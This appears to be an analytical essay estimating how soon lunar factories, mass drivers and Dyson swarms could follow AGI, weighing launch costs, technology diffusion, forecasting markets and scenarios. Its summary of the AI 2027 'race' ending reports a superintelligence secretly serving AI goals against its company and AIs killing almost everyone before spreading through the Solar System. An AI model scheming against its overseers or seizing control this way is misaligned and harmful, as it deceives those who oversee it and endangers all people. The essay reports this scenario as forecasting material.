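In *How to build a lunar mass driver* (2026), Casey Handmer, a physicist who runs the synthetic fuel company Terraform Industries, works out when a lunar factory would start to make sense for the AI satellite business. He starts from the fact that chips make up most of an AI satellite's cost but weigh almost nothing, while cheap solar panels and radiators make up most of its mass.

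Launching is therefore a small part of the cost of putting an AI satellite into service. Handmer calculates that it would be only 5% at $500 per kilogram, and Starship launches might eventually cost $100 per kilogram. A mass driver could not save enough on launches to pay for itself unless launches from Earth reached their limit and the price rose sharply, perhaps to the Space Shuttle's $50,000 per kilogram. At that price, by his other figures, launching would be about 84% of the cost.

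In February 2026 Handmer put the limit on launches from Earth at about 10,000 Starship flights a year, enough for about 100 GW, after which the mass of the satellites would have to come from the Moon. By May he had raised the limit roughly tenfold, and he now argues that 67,000 flights a year could launch 1 TW and that a mass driver "must transcend this scale". That would be one flight every eight minutes, which seven or eight launch pads could handle if each were ready again within an hour. A year's fuel for these flights would be equivalent to less than a week of the world's oil production. He mentions possible damage to the upper atmosphere but doesn't estimate it, and this could turn out to be the real limit.

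The number of flights also depends on how much power each tonne of satellite provides. The table assumes 100 tonnes per flight.

| Satellite design | Power per tonne | Flights for 100 GW a year | Flights for 1 TW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's first model | 70 kW | 14,000 | 143,000 |
| SpaceX's long-term goal | 100 kW | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Handmer's assumption | 150 kW | 6,700 | 67,000 |

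Cheaper rockets and lighter satellites would postpone the move to the Moon. On Handmer's argument, a company that only wanted orbital computing would have little reason to build lunar factories until it was adding between 0.1 and 1 TW a year. One terawatt is about 5% of the world's energy use. AGI could bring that point forward by creating far more demand for computing, but robots could also delay it by expanding launch capacity on Earth.

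The tenfold change in Handmer's threshold would delay the move by only just over three years if launch capacity doubled every year, but by 12 years at the growth rate of 2012–2025.

Handmer describes two versions of the mass driver. One launches raw rock into lunar orbit, where factories refine it using constant sunlight. The other launches refined material or finished parts. Launching raw rock needs far less machinery on the Moon, so it would be easier to start, but it moves the problem of manufacturing closure into orbit without solving it. Blue Origin, a rocket company, has demonstrated a way of turning lunar soil into a working solar panel. Handmer does not know whether such a panel would generate the energy used in its manufacture quickly enough to be useful.

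### Starcloud's dates for lunar and asteroid resources

Starcloud, a startup that plans 88,000 data centre satellites, launched its first in November 2025, carrying one high-end Nvidia chip. In December 2025 its chief executive, Philip Johnston, told Murphy, one of his investors, in *Forecast 2050* that he expected large-scale manufacturing on the Moon to begin within ten years and asteroid mining to be a big business in 10 to 20 years. But when he ranked the industries that would drive the space economy, he put the use of resources from the Moon and then the asteroid belt 20 to 30 years away, or between about 2045 and 2055. He expected computing to be perhaps a hundred times as important as anything else.

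These dates are compatible if the early mines and factories stay small for a decade or so. The dates also depend on robots. Johnston expects Tesla to be mass-producing its humanoid robot, Optimus, within five years, and thinks putting a thousand of them on the Moon in spacesuits would be easier than putting one person there. His forecast therefore assumes robots nearly as capable as those that some other estimates take as their starting point.

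His case for asteroid mining depends on cheaper launches. Companies can now afford to send a mission perhaps every year and a half, so they learn slowly and cannot take risks. He wants them to launch one a month. More frequent launches would let a company try more designs at once but would not bring results back sooner. With a 15-month trip to Ceres, a company launching every month would send about 15 missions before the first one arrived. Missions to nearby asteroids would give faster feedback.

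### What independent analysts expect

Analysts who don't sell satellites are more doubtful about plans for both orbit and the Moon. In Via Satellite's *Mapping the Future of Space in 2040* (2026), Pacome Revillon, head of the consultancy Novaspace, says power in space will cost at least three or four times as much as on Earth for the foreseeable future. He thinks orbital data centres might begin to make economic sense in ten years, mostly for governments that need very secure computing. By contrast, Musk wrote in February that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years.

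Neither shows a calculation there. Revillon's price gap also matters less for AI than for most industries, because electricity is only part of the cost. SpaceX cites an industry estimate that processors and other computing equipment make up about 70% of the cost of building a data centre. A company that could not get a grid connection on Earth might pay several times as much for power to get its chips running a year earlier, but otherwise it would have little reason to leave Earth.

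Revillon thinks between 50,000 and 500,000 satellites could be in orbit in ten years, up from about 16,000 today. Dallas Kasaboski of the consultancy Analysys Mason thinks the number could easily reach 100,000, although he expects only a handful of the announced data centre projects to happen. He finds it hard to imagine a company making money on the Moon without selling to a government. Revillon also expects government contracts to pay for most lunar work for at least the next decade.

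Public money could still pay for the first pilot plants. Westerdahl says NASA has committed an extra $20 billion over seven years to a Moon base, which is 40 times the launch cost that Metzger and colleagues estimated for their 12-tonne project. That looks like enough to test a small lunar factory if NASA chose to, but a base designed for astronauts and science would need different machines from a factory.

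### Market forecasts and models of asteroid mining

Forecasts for the whole space economy include very little industry beyond Earth. The World Economic Forum and the consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2024 that the space economy would grow from $630 billion in 2023 to $1.8 trillion in 2035. More than half of the 2035 figure is revenue that companies earn on Earth with help from satellites, such as fares from taxi apps that rely on satellite navigation. Most of the rest is satellites, launches and the services they provide. The bank Morgan Stanley had earlier forecast a space economy of about $1.1 trillion in 2040, with satellite internet providing at least half of the growth. Its 2040 figure is lower than the 2035 one largely because the two forecasts count different things. Neither includes a significant amount of mining.

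SpaceX's estimate of its possible market is more than ten times as large, at $28.5 trillion. AI makes up 93% of that, mostly business software, and the space segment makes up 1.3%. The company lists asteroid mining and lunar manufacturing among its "future markets". Investors who value SpaceX on these figures are mostly betting on AI, so a high share price would be weak evidence that they expect large-scale space industry soon.

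Andreas Hein, Robert Matheson and Dan Fries published a cost model of asteroid mining in *Acta Astronautica* in 2020. It compares selling water in space with bringing platinum back to Earth. Profits depend heavily on how much material the equipment can process relative to its own mass, and on spreading development costs over many spacecraft. Large deliveries of platinum would also lower its price. This would matter much less to a self-replicating industry, which would not need to sell metal to Earth.

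In a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Maxwell Fleming and colleagues used a model of economic growth to study a switch from mining on Earth to mining in space. They found that the switch could let people use more metal while limiting environmental damage on Earth. Their model is more useful for studying the effects of cheap space mining than for predicting when it will become cheap.

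None of these market forecasts or mining models includes AGI. SpaceX's filing does discuss it, but as a source of demand. The company expects AGI to need vast amounts of computing, which it hopes to sell. The filing doesn't estimate how much faster AGI could design a lunar refinery, or how costs would change if robots built other robots. The forecasts are therefore best read as a baseline for a world where people still do most of the work. At the 9% annual growth implied by the World Economic Forum and McKinsey, the space economy doubles about every eight years.

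### Extending ordinary growth for centuries

The longest estimates come from applying ordinary growth rates to the resources of the whole Solar System. In 2019 the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed that people use no more than an eighth of those resources and leave the rest as wilderness. They calculated that growth of 3.5% a year, based on iron production since the Industrial Revolution, would reach that limit in about 400 years. They chose an eighth because it leaves three doublings, or about 60 years, to slow down before the resources run out.

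At 3.5% a year an industry doubles about every 20 years, so 400 years is about 20 doublings. If it doubled every year, 20 doublings would take 20 years. Using the same total amount of material would take slightly longer, about 24 years, because a faster-growing industry has used less by the time it reaches a given size. The 60 years left for slowing down would shrink to three years.

Both versions start with a large industry. The 400 years roughly fits a space industry that begins by mining about 1.5 billion tonnes of iron a year, as much as people now mine on Earth. An industry that began with 1,000 tonnes a year would need another 20 doublings to reach that level, which would add about 20 years at one doubling a year and more than 400 years at 3.5% annual growth.

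The physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar calculation in 1960, in the article that introduced what is now called a Dyson sphere. He estimated that population and industry, growing at 1% a year, could increase a trillionfold in about 3,000 years and could by then use the Sun's whole output and the mass of Jupiter. The table applies four growth rates to a millionfold increase, roughly that in Elvis and Milligan's calculation, and to Dyson's trillionfold increase.

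| Growth per year | Doubling time | Millionfold growth | Trillionfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Dyson) | 70 years | 1,400 years | 2,800 years |
| 3.5% (Elvis and Milligan) | 20 years | 400 years | 800 years |
| 9% (World Economic Forum and McKinsey) | 8 years | 160 years | 320 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 20 years | 40 years |

As in the Mercury example, the growth rate matters far more than the target. Dyson wanted to persuade astronomers to look for infrared radiation from other civilisations, not to predict when people would build anything. He only had to show that even very slow growth would fill a solar system in a tiny fraction of a star's lifetime.

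## Evidence from how fast past technologies were developed and adopted

The market forecasts show slow growth partly because they leave out AGI. Some researchers who take advanced AI seriously still expect its economic effects to take decades, because earlier technologies took decades to spread after they first worked. For space industry, their argument applies mainly to the delay before machines beyond Earth start to multiply.

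### The "normal technology" argument

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy "on the timescale of decades". They separate four stages, each with its own speed limit. They give no estimate for space industry, so the last column of the table, which applies the stages to a lunar factory, is an inference from their argument.

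| Stage | For AI | For a lunar factory |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | New methods, such as large language models | AI that can run robots unattended |
| Products | Tools that businesses can use | A refinery and robots that work in lunar dust |
| Adoption | People and firms choose the tools and learn to use them | Someone pays for a factory and sends it |
| Reorganisation | Firms, professions and laws change to suit the technology | Suppliers, launch companies and property law adapt to it |

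Better AI most directly speeds up invention. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if AI keeps improving quickly. They argue that an AI that improves its own design would still face obstacles outside the laboratory. One of their examples is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

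Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects economically transformative AI to arrive gradually over the next couple of decades. He says his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Many of the fast estimates for space industry assume such a discontinuity. He doubts that self-improvement alone would be enough, because proving a new medical treatment takes 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, no matter how intelligent its inventor is.

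As a more specific reason for delay, he also cites his team's finding that AI agents became far more accurate over about two years but only five or ten percentage points more reliable. He thinks an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where mistakes have serious consequences, and working without supervision. A self-building lunar factory would need agents with all three.

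### Why electric motors took 45 years

Factory electrification is the standard historical case. American factories began using electric motors in the early 1880s, but in 1900 motors still supplied less than 5% of their mechanical power, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that the share had passed 50% by 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929. Devine (1983) estimates that the whole change took 45 years and calls it perhaps the most rapid and complete energy transition on record, so electrification is one of the quicker examples.

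The economic benefits came late too. For about three decades, US manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it, then more than 5% a year faster between 1919 and 1929. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam also did not noticeably raise British productivity until after 1830, because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy.

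David and Wright attribute most of the delay in electrification to old factories that still worked. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning a shaft that ran the length of the building, with belts to every machine. Swapping the engine for one large motor saved little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners build light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order the work needed. These gains usually required a new building, and few owners would scrap one that was still usable.

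This kind of delay depends on how fast the economy grows, so a lag measured in a slowly growing economy is a poor guide to a fast-growing one. If every new factory uses motors from the start and nobody converts or scraps an old one, motors will supply 80% of the power once industry has grown fivefold. That takes 41 years at 4% growth a year, but two years and four months if industry doubles every year. The 41-year figure is close to electricity's 45 years partly by luck, because many owners chose steam even for new equipment until about 1910, while others added motors to old plants.

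The Moon has no old factories, which removes the main cause of the delay David and Wright describe. But a lunar industry would lack the customers and suppliers that electrified factories had. Even if AI took 20 years to spread through industry on Earth and lunar factories then took as long to spread as electric motors did, large-scale space industry would arrive about 65 years after AGI. The historical record implies centuries only if you also assume that industry keeps growing at ordinary rates, as Elvis and Milligan did in their 400-year calculation.

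### How far AI had spread by late 2026

People have taken up AI quickly. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs by the second quarter of 2026, seven years after its first usable product. The internet had reached about that level at a similar age, but personal computers took 16 years. Adoption is lower among companies, with 24% of US employers using AI for any purpose by October 2026.

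AI is used much less in the trades a space industry would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts AI use at 18% in the US information sector and 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Humanoid robots are still rare.

In December 2025 the IMF called AI's contribution to productivity modest so far, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found no aggregate economic effect as of April 2026. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies' use of ChatGPT, warns against mistaking rapid adoption for transformed productivity, because firms still have to find good uses for AI and reorganize their work around them.

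Esposito and Zhang found that, in US data up to the first quarter of 2026, industries more exposed to language models had neither lost more jobs at existing workplaces nor gained more at new ones. In their model, a sudden 50% gain in the efficiency of AI computing immediately cuts paid working hours by about 4.6%, a drop that the data rule out. The same gain spread over seven years cuts hours by only 0.23% at the lowest point, which is too little to detect, so the data fit a gradual transformation and no transformation equally well.

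Small effects from AI today would not rule out large ones soon. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, gave Epoch AI the example of a colleague who has to write him an email and then discuss it on a call. An AI could write the email, but she would have to study it before the call, so writing it herself is faster. AI would save her time only if it also handled the call, and then it would free all the time she spends on both tasks. If much work is like this, growth would start later than we would expect from counting automated tasks, and then rise more suddenly. A lunar factory is an extreme case, because one repair that needs a person can stop the whole plant.

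### Compressing a century into a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much AI would speed up ordinary technological progress, rather than how long earlier technologies took to spread. They calculate that AI systems become about ten times as efficient to run each year, while the computing power available for them grows 2.5-fold. The amount of research AI can do therefore grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. They conclude that once AI's total research effort matches that of humans, a century of technological progress would probably take less than a decade.

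Doubling research effort does not double the speed of progress. Suppose that speed rises with the square root of total effort, and that AI research effort continues to grow 25-fold a year. A year after AI research matched human research, total effort would be 26 times what humans provide alone, and progress would be about five times as fast as without AI. It would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

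Trammell objects that researchers cannot divide up a problem without limit. No matter how many engineers work on an assembly line, they can improve it only so much in five minutes. But he adds that much of the difficulty comes from people communicating slowly and understanding only their own part of a project. A single AI several times the size of today's could understand more of the project at once, which would raise the limit on how fast it can progress.

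In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use the compressed century as an example of what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle to its use. That is unfair to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect an uneven speed-up, with mathematics and computer science accelerating most and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, accelerating much less.

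As in the earlier nanotechnology example, the work that AI speeds up least has a large effect on the total. Suppose that, of 100 years of ordinary progress, 70 depend mainly on thinking and simulation, which AI makes ten times as fast. The other 30 depend on building and testing things, which it makes only three times as fast. If the work has to happen in sequence,

years needed = 70 ÷ 10 + 30 ÷ 3 = 17

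With a uniform tenfold speed-up, the century of work would have taken 10 years. The slower work took up 30% of the original century but takes up 59% of the compressed period. The table shows the total time for other speeds.

| Speed-up of building and testing | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 years | 31 years |
| 2 times | 22 years | 16 years |
| 3 times | 17 years | 11 years |
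| 10 times | 10 years | 4 years |

At three times the normal speed, building and testing would still take 10 years even if the thinking took no time. If 5 of the 30 years of building and testing could not be sped up at all, the total would rise from 17 years to about 20, and those 5 years would make up a quarter of it. But some building and testing can go on while AI works on other problems, and if the two kinds of work overlapped completely, the 17 years would fall to 10.

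This method covers only the time needed to develop technology, not the growth that follows. It also needs an estimate of how long ordinary progress would take, and nobody has a reliable one for a self-building lunar factory. If ordinary progress took 50 years, with the same proportions, the compressed time would be eight and a half years.

### Tests that AI cannot hurry

Spaceflight has several steps that better engineers cannot shorten much. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century running ten times as fast, which puts the first Moon landing less than four years after the first non-stop flight across the Pacific. NASA first launched its Saturn V Moon rocket in November 1967, and the sixth launch, 20 months later, carried the crew that landed on the Moon. At ten times the speed, the six launches would have been about 12 days apart on average. Apollo 9, one of the test missions, spent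 ten days in space, which would have left engineers about two days to study the results and change the next spacecraft. AI might be able to study the results in that time, but the changes would probably take longer.

The time from design to first flight also depends on who builds the rocket. SpaceX announced Falcon 9 in 2005 and flew it in 2010. The US Congress ordered NASA's larger Space Launch System in 2010, and it first flew in 2022. Differences in how the two organisations work probably explain part of the gap, which suggests that a company with AI engineers and robot builders could save years.

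MOXIE, a small device that made oxygen from Martian air, was the first machine to make a useful product from another planet's raw material. Its history shows how the remaining time divides into development, travel and operation. NASA chose it in 2014 and launched it on the Perseverance rover in 2020. The journey took nearly seven months. The device then ran 16 times over about two years and made 122 g of oxygen in total.

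Suppose AI made the six years of preparation ten times as fast, and engineers wanted to test a successor through all the seasons of one Martian year. Preparation and travel would take about seven months each, and the test 23 months. The total would be just over three years instead of nine, with the test making up almost two-thirds of it. Missing a launch opportunity could add as much as 26 months, because Earth and Mars line up for a fuel-saving trip only once in that period. Tests on the Moon would be quicker, since equipment gets there within days and goes through a full day-night cycle every month.

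Engineers can speed up some tests. A part that has to last five years on the Moon will go through about 62 cycles of heat and cold, and a chamber on Earth that completed a cycle every two days could reproduce them in four months. Such tests work less well for damage that engineers have not foreseen, such as dust that slowly gets past a seal while radiation makes the seal brittle.

Machines in a fast-growing industry don't have to last long, which also reduces the need for long tests. If the industry doubles every year, only about 3% of its machines are more than five years old. Clinical trials are a poor comparison for this testing because researchers must protect patients from harm, whereas a company could run a hundred refinery designs at once and let most of them break.

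Kapoor and colleagues start their analysis from obstacles like these. For medicine, they would ask whether computer simulations could replace part of a trial. Simulations might likewise replace some of the testing of a lunar refinery, but they would need data on wear that nobody has yet collected.

### Whether AI workers would spread faster than machines did

Binder accepts that slow diffusion could delay an industrial explosion but argues that it could not prevent one. He expects AGI to spread more like skilled workers joining an economy than like cars or trains. Cars needed roads and fuel stations, but a firm can give a skilled new employee a task in its existing office. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a stronger version of this argument, in which highly capable systems learn on the job and solve the problems that slow their own adoption. Historical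 lags would then be a poor guide, because technologies such as the steam engine could not help their users work out how to adopt them.

As Binder acknowledges, the comparison with skilled workers is strongest for software, because physical work requires building robots first. The economist Tyler Cowen notes that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well, and he thinks slow human decisions rule out rebuilding the economy around AI in a year or two. His objection is convincing for hospitals, schools and government offices, where people will keep deciding how the work is done. It is weaker for a new company that uses AI and robots from its first day.

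Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, told Wiblin in July 2026 that a superintelligence fresh from a data centre might resemble a brilliant graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but would need experience before running Apple. He guesses that reaching senior-level competence could take anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Copies of an AI could shorten the wait by pooling what they learn, but they would still have to wait for events to happen before learning from them.

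Ord was discussing jobs on Earth, but his point applies directly to the Moon. Nobody has run a lunar refinery, so an AI could not learn the work from records or experienced colleagues. A thousand refineries running for one year would produce a thousand years of operating data, but none of it would show how a refinery behaves in its third year.

Ord thinks self-improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but that the possibility is credible enough to prepare for. His median date for transformative AI is 2038. He defines transformative AI more strictly than Karnofsky does, as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and has at least doubled the speed of scientific progress. An estimate that starts from that point has to include any time the AI then needs to become good at its jobs. If progress only doubled in speed, the century of progress in the worked example would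 take 50 years, so the compressed-century estimates depend on a much larger acceleration than Ord's definition requires.

### What survives if robots can replace human labour

If robots can do all the work, most of what slowed the adoption of electricity no longer applies. The builders of a lunar factory would have no old equipment to protect and no workforce to retrain. Once one AI had learned to repair a furnace, every copy of it could do the same. The builders would still need time to make the first equipment, test it where it will be used, and get permission to send it.

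The first two probably take years. Suppose a lunar refinery needs three rounds of design and testing, and each round ordinarily involves three years of designing the equipment, two of building and launching it, and one of running it on the Moon. The programme would take 18 years. If AI made design 100 times as fast and robots made building and launching four times as fast, each round would take about a year and a half and the programme about four years and seven months. Running the equipment would take three of those years. Testing many designs at once might remove a round and cut the total to about three years. These inputs are illustrative, but the delay would reach several decades only with many more rounds or much longer tests.

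Getting permission could take longer, and robots would not help much with it. On Earth, some country would probably allow the factories, but very few countries can launch hundreds of tonnes of equipment to the Moon. A company elsewhere would have to build its own rockets or get one of those countries to carry its cargo. If those few governments agreed to wait, they could delay space industry for as long as the agreement lasted, even while factories on Earth kept doubling.

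## Expert judgement, forecasting platforms and scenarios

Factory data and engineering designs don't show whether governments would permit a large space industry or whether anyone would pay for one. Some forecasters combine these questions with the technical ones in a single judgement, and their conclusions differ greatly. Users of one forecasting website give a 0.3% chance that anyone will be building a Dyson swarm five years after AGI. In a well-known scenario by AI researchers, robots are spreading through the Solar System about two years after superintelligence.

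### What Metaculus forecasters expect five years after AGI

Metaculus is a website where volunteers estimate probabilities and earn points for accuracy. In July 2024 it opened *Five Years After AGI* (Metaculus, 2024), a series of 33 questions. The table compares one of them, *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024), with others in the series. Brackets show the middle half of the forecast range.

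| Five years after AGI | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Dyson swarm is under construction | 0.3% | 46 | November 2025 |
| A spacecraft has overtaken Voyager 1 | 0.8% | 40 | November 2025 |
| Fusion supplies over 10% of the world's energy | 20% | 66 | November 2025 |
| World energy use per year | 422,000 TWh (243,000–967,000) | 28 | November 2025 |
| World economic growth per year | 7.4% (3.4–11.6%) | 35 | October 2026 |
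| Someone has uploaded a human mind | 4.5% | 85 | October 2026 |
| Humans are extinct | 1% | 168 | October 2026 |

The energy forecast is about 2.4 times present use. That is close to the early growth in Binder's model, where US electricity output grows about two and a half times in the first five years. Someone who accepted his model could still think a Dyson swarm unlikely by the end of those five years, because they would cover little more than the slow start of the build-out.

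The growth forecast is harder to reconcile with the energy forecast. At 7.4% a year, the world economy would grow by only 43% in five years, while energy use would more than double. Different people answered the two questions, in different years, so the answers don't describe one consistent future.

Very few forecasters expected industry to come near the Earth's limits. In February 2025, the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024) showed a 0.4% chance of use above 100 million TWh a year. That threshold is about 570 times present use and nearly twice what Binder's panels could supply if they covered all land.

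The Voyager question is more about spacecraft technology than industry. If AGI arrives in late 2030, Voyager 1 will be about 205 times as far from the Sun as Earth is five years later. A spacecraft launched two years after AGI would have to average about 320 km a second to catch it by then, 19 times Voyager's speed. At close to the speed of light the trip would take little more than a day, so the forecasters do not share Cotra's expectation of near-light-speed spacecraft within a couple of years.

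#### How much the 0.3% shows

Forecasters disagreed widely, which a single figure doesn't show. In December 2024, Metaculus gave the chance of a Dyson swarm as 1%, but the middle half of the 37 forecasts ran from 0.1%, the lowest figure the site accepts, to 10%. The median forecast that month for Metaculus' question *Five years after AGI, will another spacecraft have overtaken Voyager 1* was 2%, but the average was 6.6% because a few people gave much higher answers.

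The scoring also gives people little reason to work out whether the right answer is 0.3% or 3%. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q,

average loss = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Forecasting 0.3% when the true chance is 3% lowers a forecaster's log score by about 0.04 on average, compared with 0.37 for forecasting 50% when the true chance is 90%. A volunteer who wants a good score should therefore spend the time on other questions, especially as this one isn't due to resolve until January 2036.

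Even that date may be too early. In October 2026 the median Metaculus date for AGI was November 2030, so the five years would end only weeks before the question is due to resolve. If AGI came after 2030, Metaculus would have to move the resolution date. The AGI forecast is also unstable, as its median was April 2033 as recently as February 2026. The 0.3% predates that change.

The definition of AGI also matters. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* lists the four tests in Metaculus's main AGI question. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, and score highly on sets of academic exams and programming problems. Forecasters on the Dyson question may have used this definition or a stricter one.

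A system could pass all four tests without being able to run a factory, let alone design a lunar refinery. *Forecasting AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about office work and calls the question only a rough proxy for the arrival of AGI. It adds that the proxy can also fail in the other direction, because an AI that could do all intellectual work might arrive before one that could build the model car. In the first case, the five years would start too early to be very informative about an AI-run economy. In the second, they would start after AI had already spent some time designing robots.

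In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was that superintelligence would arrive 28 months after "weakly general" AI, with a quarter of the probability beyond 117 months. The median date for weakly general AI was September 2027. Adding the two medians puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI, which is supposedly a lesser achievement. Medians don't add exactly, but this order suggests that many people were forecasting their own idea of AGI rather than the tests set out in the questions.

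The series also assumes that AGI does not cause human extinction, unless a question says otherwise. This excludes futures in which AIs kill everyone and then build a space industry. The exclusion makes little difference to someone who shares the 1% forecast for extinction, but a large one to the Dyson question's writer, who put the chance of doom at around 60% in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*.

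The same post advises readers to look at forecasters' reasoning before relying heavily on long-range predictions, since forecasters have less of a track record on them. The 0.3% is reasonable evidence that hobbyist forecasters find the idea far-fetched, but the Dyson question had only one comment by November 2025, so nobody can tell whether they doubt the growth rate, the technology or the motive.

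The older question *Will humans have a sustainable off-world presence by 2100?* (Pshyeah, 2018) has drawn many more forecasters: 626, who put the chance at 40% in November 2025. It isn't conditional on AGI, and it concerns people rather than machines. Robots could run a very large industry with nobody living nearby, and a small settlement could survive without much industry.

### Christiano's estimate for an AI that could build a Dyson sphere

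Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead language model alignment at OpenAI, gave much higher probabilities in 2023. In the interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked him when there would be an AI "capable of building a Dyson sphere". Christiano answered 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

Both figures concern the ability to build a Dyson sphere, not the completion of one. Christiano called the wording slightly odd, because that ability belongs to a civilisation with a lot of physical infrastructure and not to an AI alone. The wording can be read in at least two ways. An AI might count as capable once it could design the machines and start an industry that would eventually build the sphere, or only once that industry was already large enough to build it.

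On the looser reading, we still have to add construction time. If the ability arrived in 2040 and someone started at once, Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule would finish the swarm in about 2076. With a lag of one month instead of five years, and ignoring heat, the swarm would be finished in about 2042. It's also possible that nobody would choose to build it.

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, ran into the same problem. In *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?*, one trader asked whether an AI would qualify if it could only draw up the plans. Another replied that it must control enough productive capacity to build the sphere, and a third asked how anyone would test that. Someone suggested asking instead when an AI would begin serious construction.

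#### The two-year gap

The interview is more useful as indirect evidence on the time from AGI to large-scale industry. Christiano said that a Dyson-capable AI by 2030 would probably require AI to be doing human jobs within three or four years of the interview. Patel took this to mean a gap of about two years between the two. Christiano agreed that it would take "a couple of years", and thought this estimate was at the long end among Patel's guests.

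He counted those years from when AI labour becomes valuable compared with human labour, well before AI can do everything a person can. He expected the gap to be weeks or months if counted from when AI can do all human cognitive work. The choice of starting event therefore changes his answer by a factor of ten or more.

Two years is extremely short if the estimate includes building the industry. Going from today's energy use to the Sun's whole output takes 44 doublings, so each would have to take about 17 days, even if growth began immediately. Binder's minimal solar power system could double about that fast, but the rest of the economy would have to keep up. The estimate is much easier to defend if it covers only the knowledge and the first machines.

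Christiano may also have understated the growth required, which he described as a factor of about a billion from today. The Sun's output is a couple of billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but about 20 trillion times the energy people use. The difference is 13 or 14 doublings, which would take more than a decade at one doubling a year.

He called his numbers "pretty made up". He had settled on them six to nine months earlier, and noticed that his guesses about the separate steps implied about 60% by 2040 instead of 40%. He was also cautious because AI had barely shown it could do very useful intellectual work, which is no longer true. Progress since then should raise his 2030 figure for the AI part of the problem, but it is much weaker evidence about the industrial part.

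#### Play-money odds on a finished sphere

Another Manifold market, *Will there be a Dyson Sphere around the Sun before 2110?*, asks about an actual structure, which must collect about 1% of the Sun's output. It and its companion markets at one point gave these odds:

| Date | Chance that the sphere exists |
|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 4% |
| Before 2050 | 9% |
| Before 2060 | 13% |
| Before 2080 | 14% |
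| Before 2100 | 17% |
| Before 2110 | 22% |

Manifold's 4% chance of collecting 1% of the Sun's output before 2040 is hard to reconcile with the 0.3% on Metaculus. The Manifold event requires about 37 doublings of world energy use, while the Metaculus question requires only that construction has begun. If AGI arrives around 2030, the Manifold deadline is only about four years later than the Metaculus one.

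The most likely explanation is that nobody has much reason to correct the price. A trader who bet against the sphere at 4% would tie up 96 units of play money for more than a decade to win 4. The odds also rise by five percentage points between 2100 and 2110, as much as between 2050 and 2090. Few people can have a good reason to expect that pattern, so the later prices probably reflect who happened to trade in each market.

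### The dates in AI 2027

Scenarios describe a sequence of events instead of giving a probability. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and wrote each period by asking what would happen next. The story splits into two endings in late 2027, when a committee at a fictional AI company must decide whether to keep using a system that may be working against the company.

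In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee carries on, and the company soon has a superintelligence that secretly serves the AIs' goals. During 2028 the United States and China set aside special economic zones where robots build factories. By early 2030 robot industry has filled these zones and large parts of the ocean. The AIs kill almost everyone that year, and their robots spread through the Solar System. By 2035 they have launched trillions of tonnes of planetary material and turned it into satellites around the Sun.

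In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to safer systems and keeps control of them. Robots become common in 2029, and people start to settle the Solar System from about 2030. The scenario gives no figure for how much they build.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, summarised both endings in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). In his summary, AI reaches superintelligence by early 2028, most of the economy is automated by about 2029, and space colonisation starts at the very end of the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Colonisation therefore starts about two to four years after superintelligence.

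#### Whether the growth is plausible

The 2035 milestone amounts to only a tiny part of the Dyson swarm it seems to describe. A trillion tonnes of collectors like Armstrong and Sandberg's would make up about six billionths of a full swarm. They would still supply nearly 40,000 times the world's present energy use, which would easily count as large-scale space industry.

It also wouldn't need especially fast growth in space. If each machine handled its own mass of material every day, about three billion tonnes of machinery could launch a trillion tonnes in a year. Reaching that size from the 256 million tonnes in the earlier example of a large shipment from a crowded Earth would take three or four doublings, and launching several trillion tonnes in a year would take about five. An industry that doubled every year could come close by 2035 if it had solved manufacturing closure before the shipment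 left.

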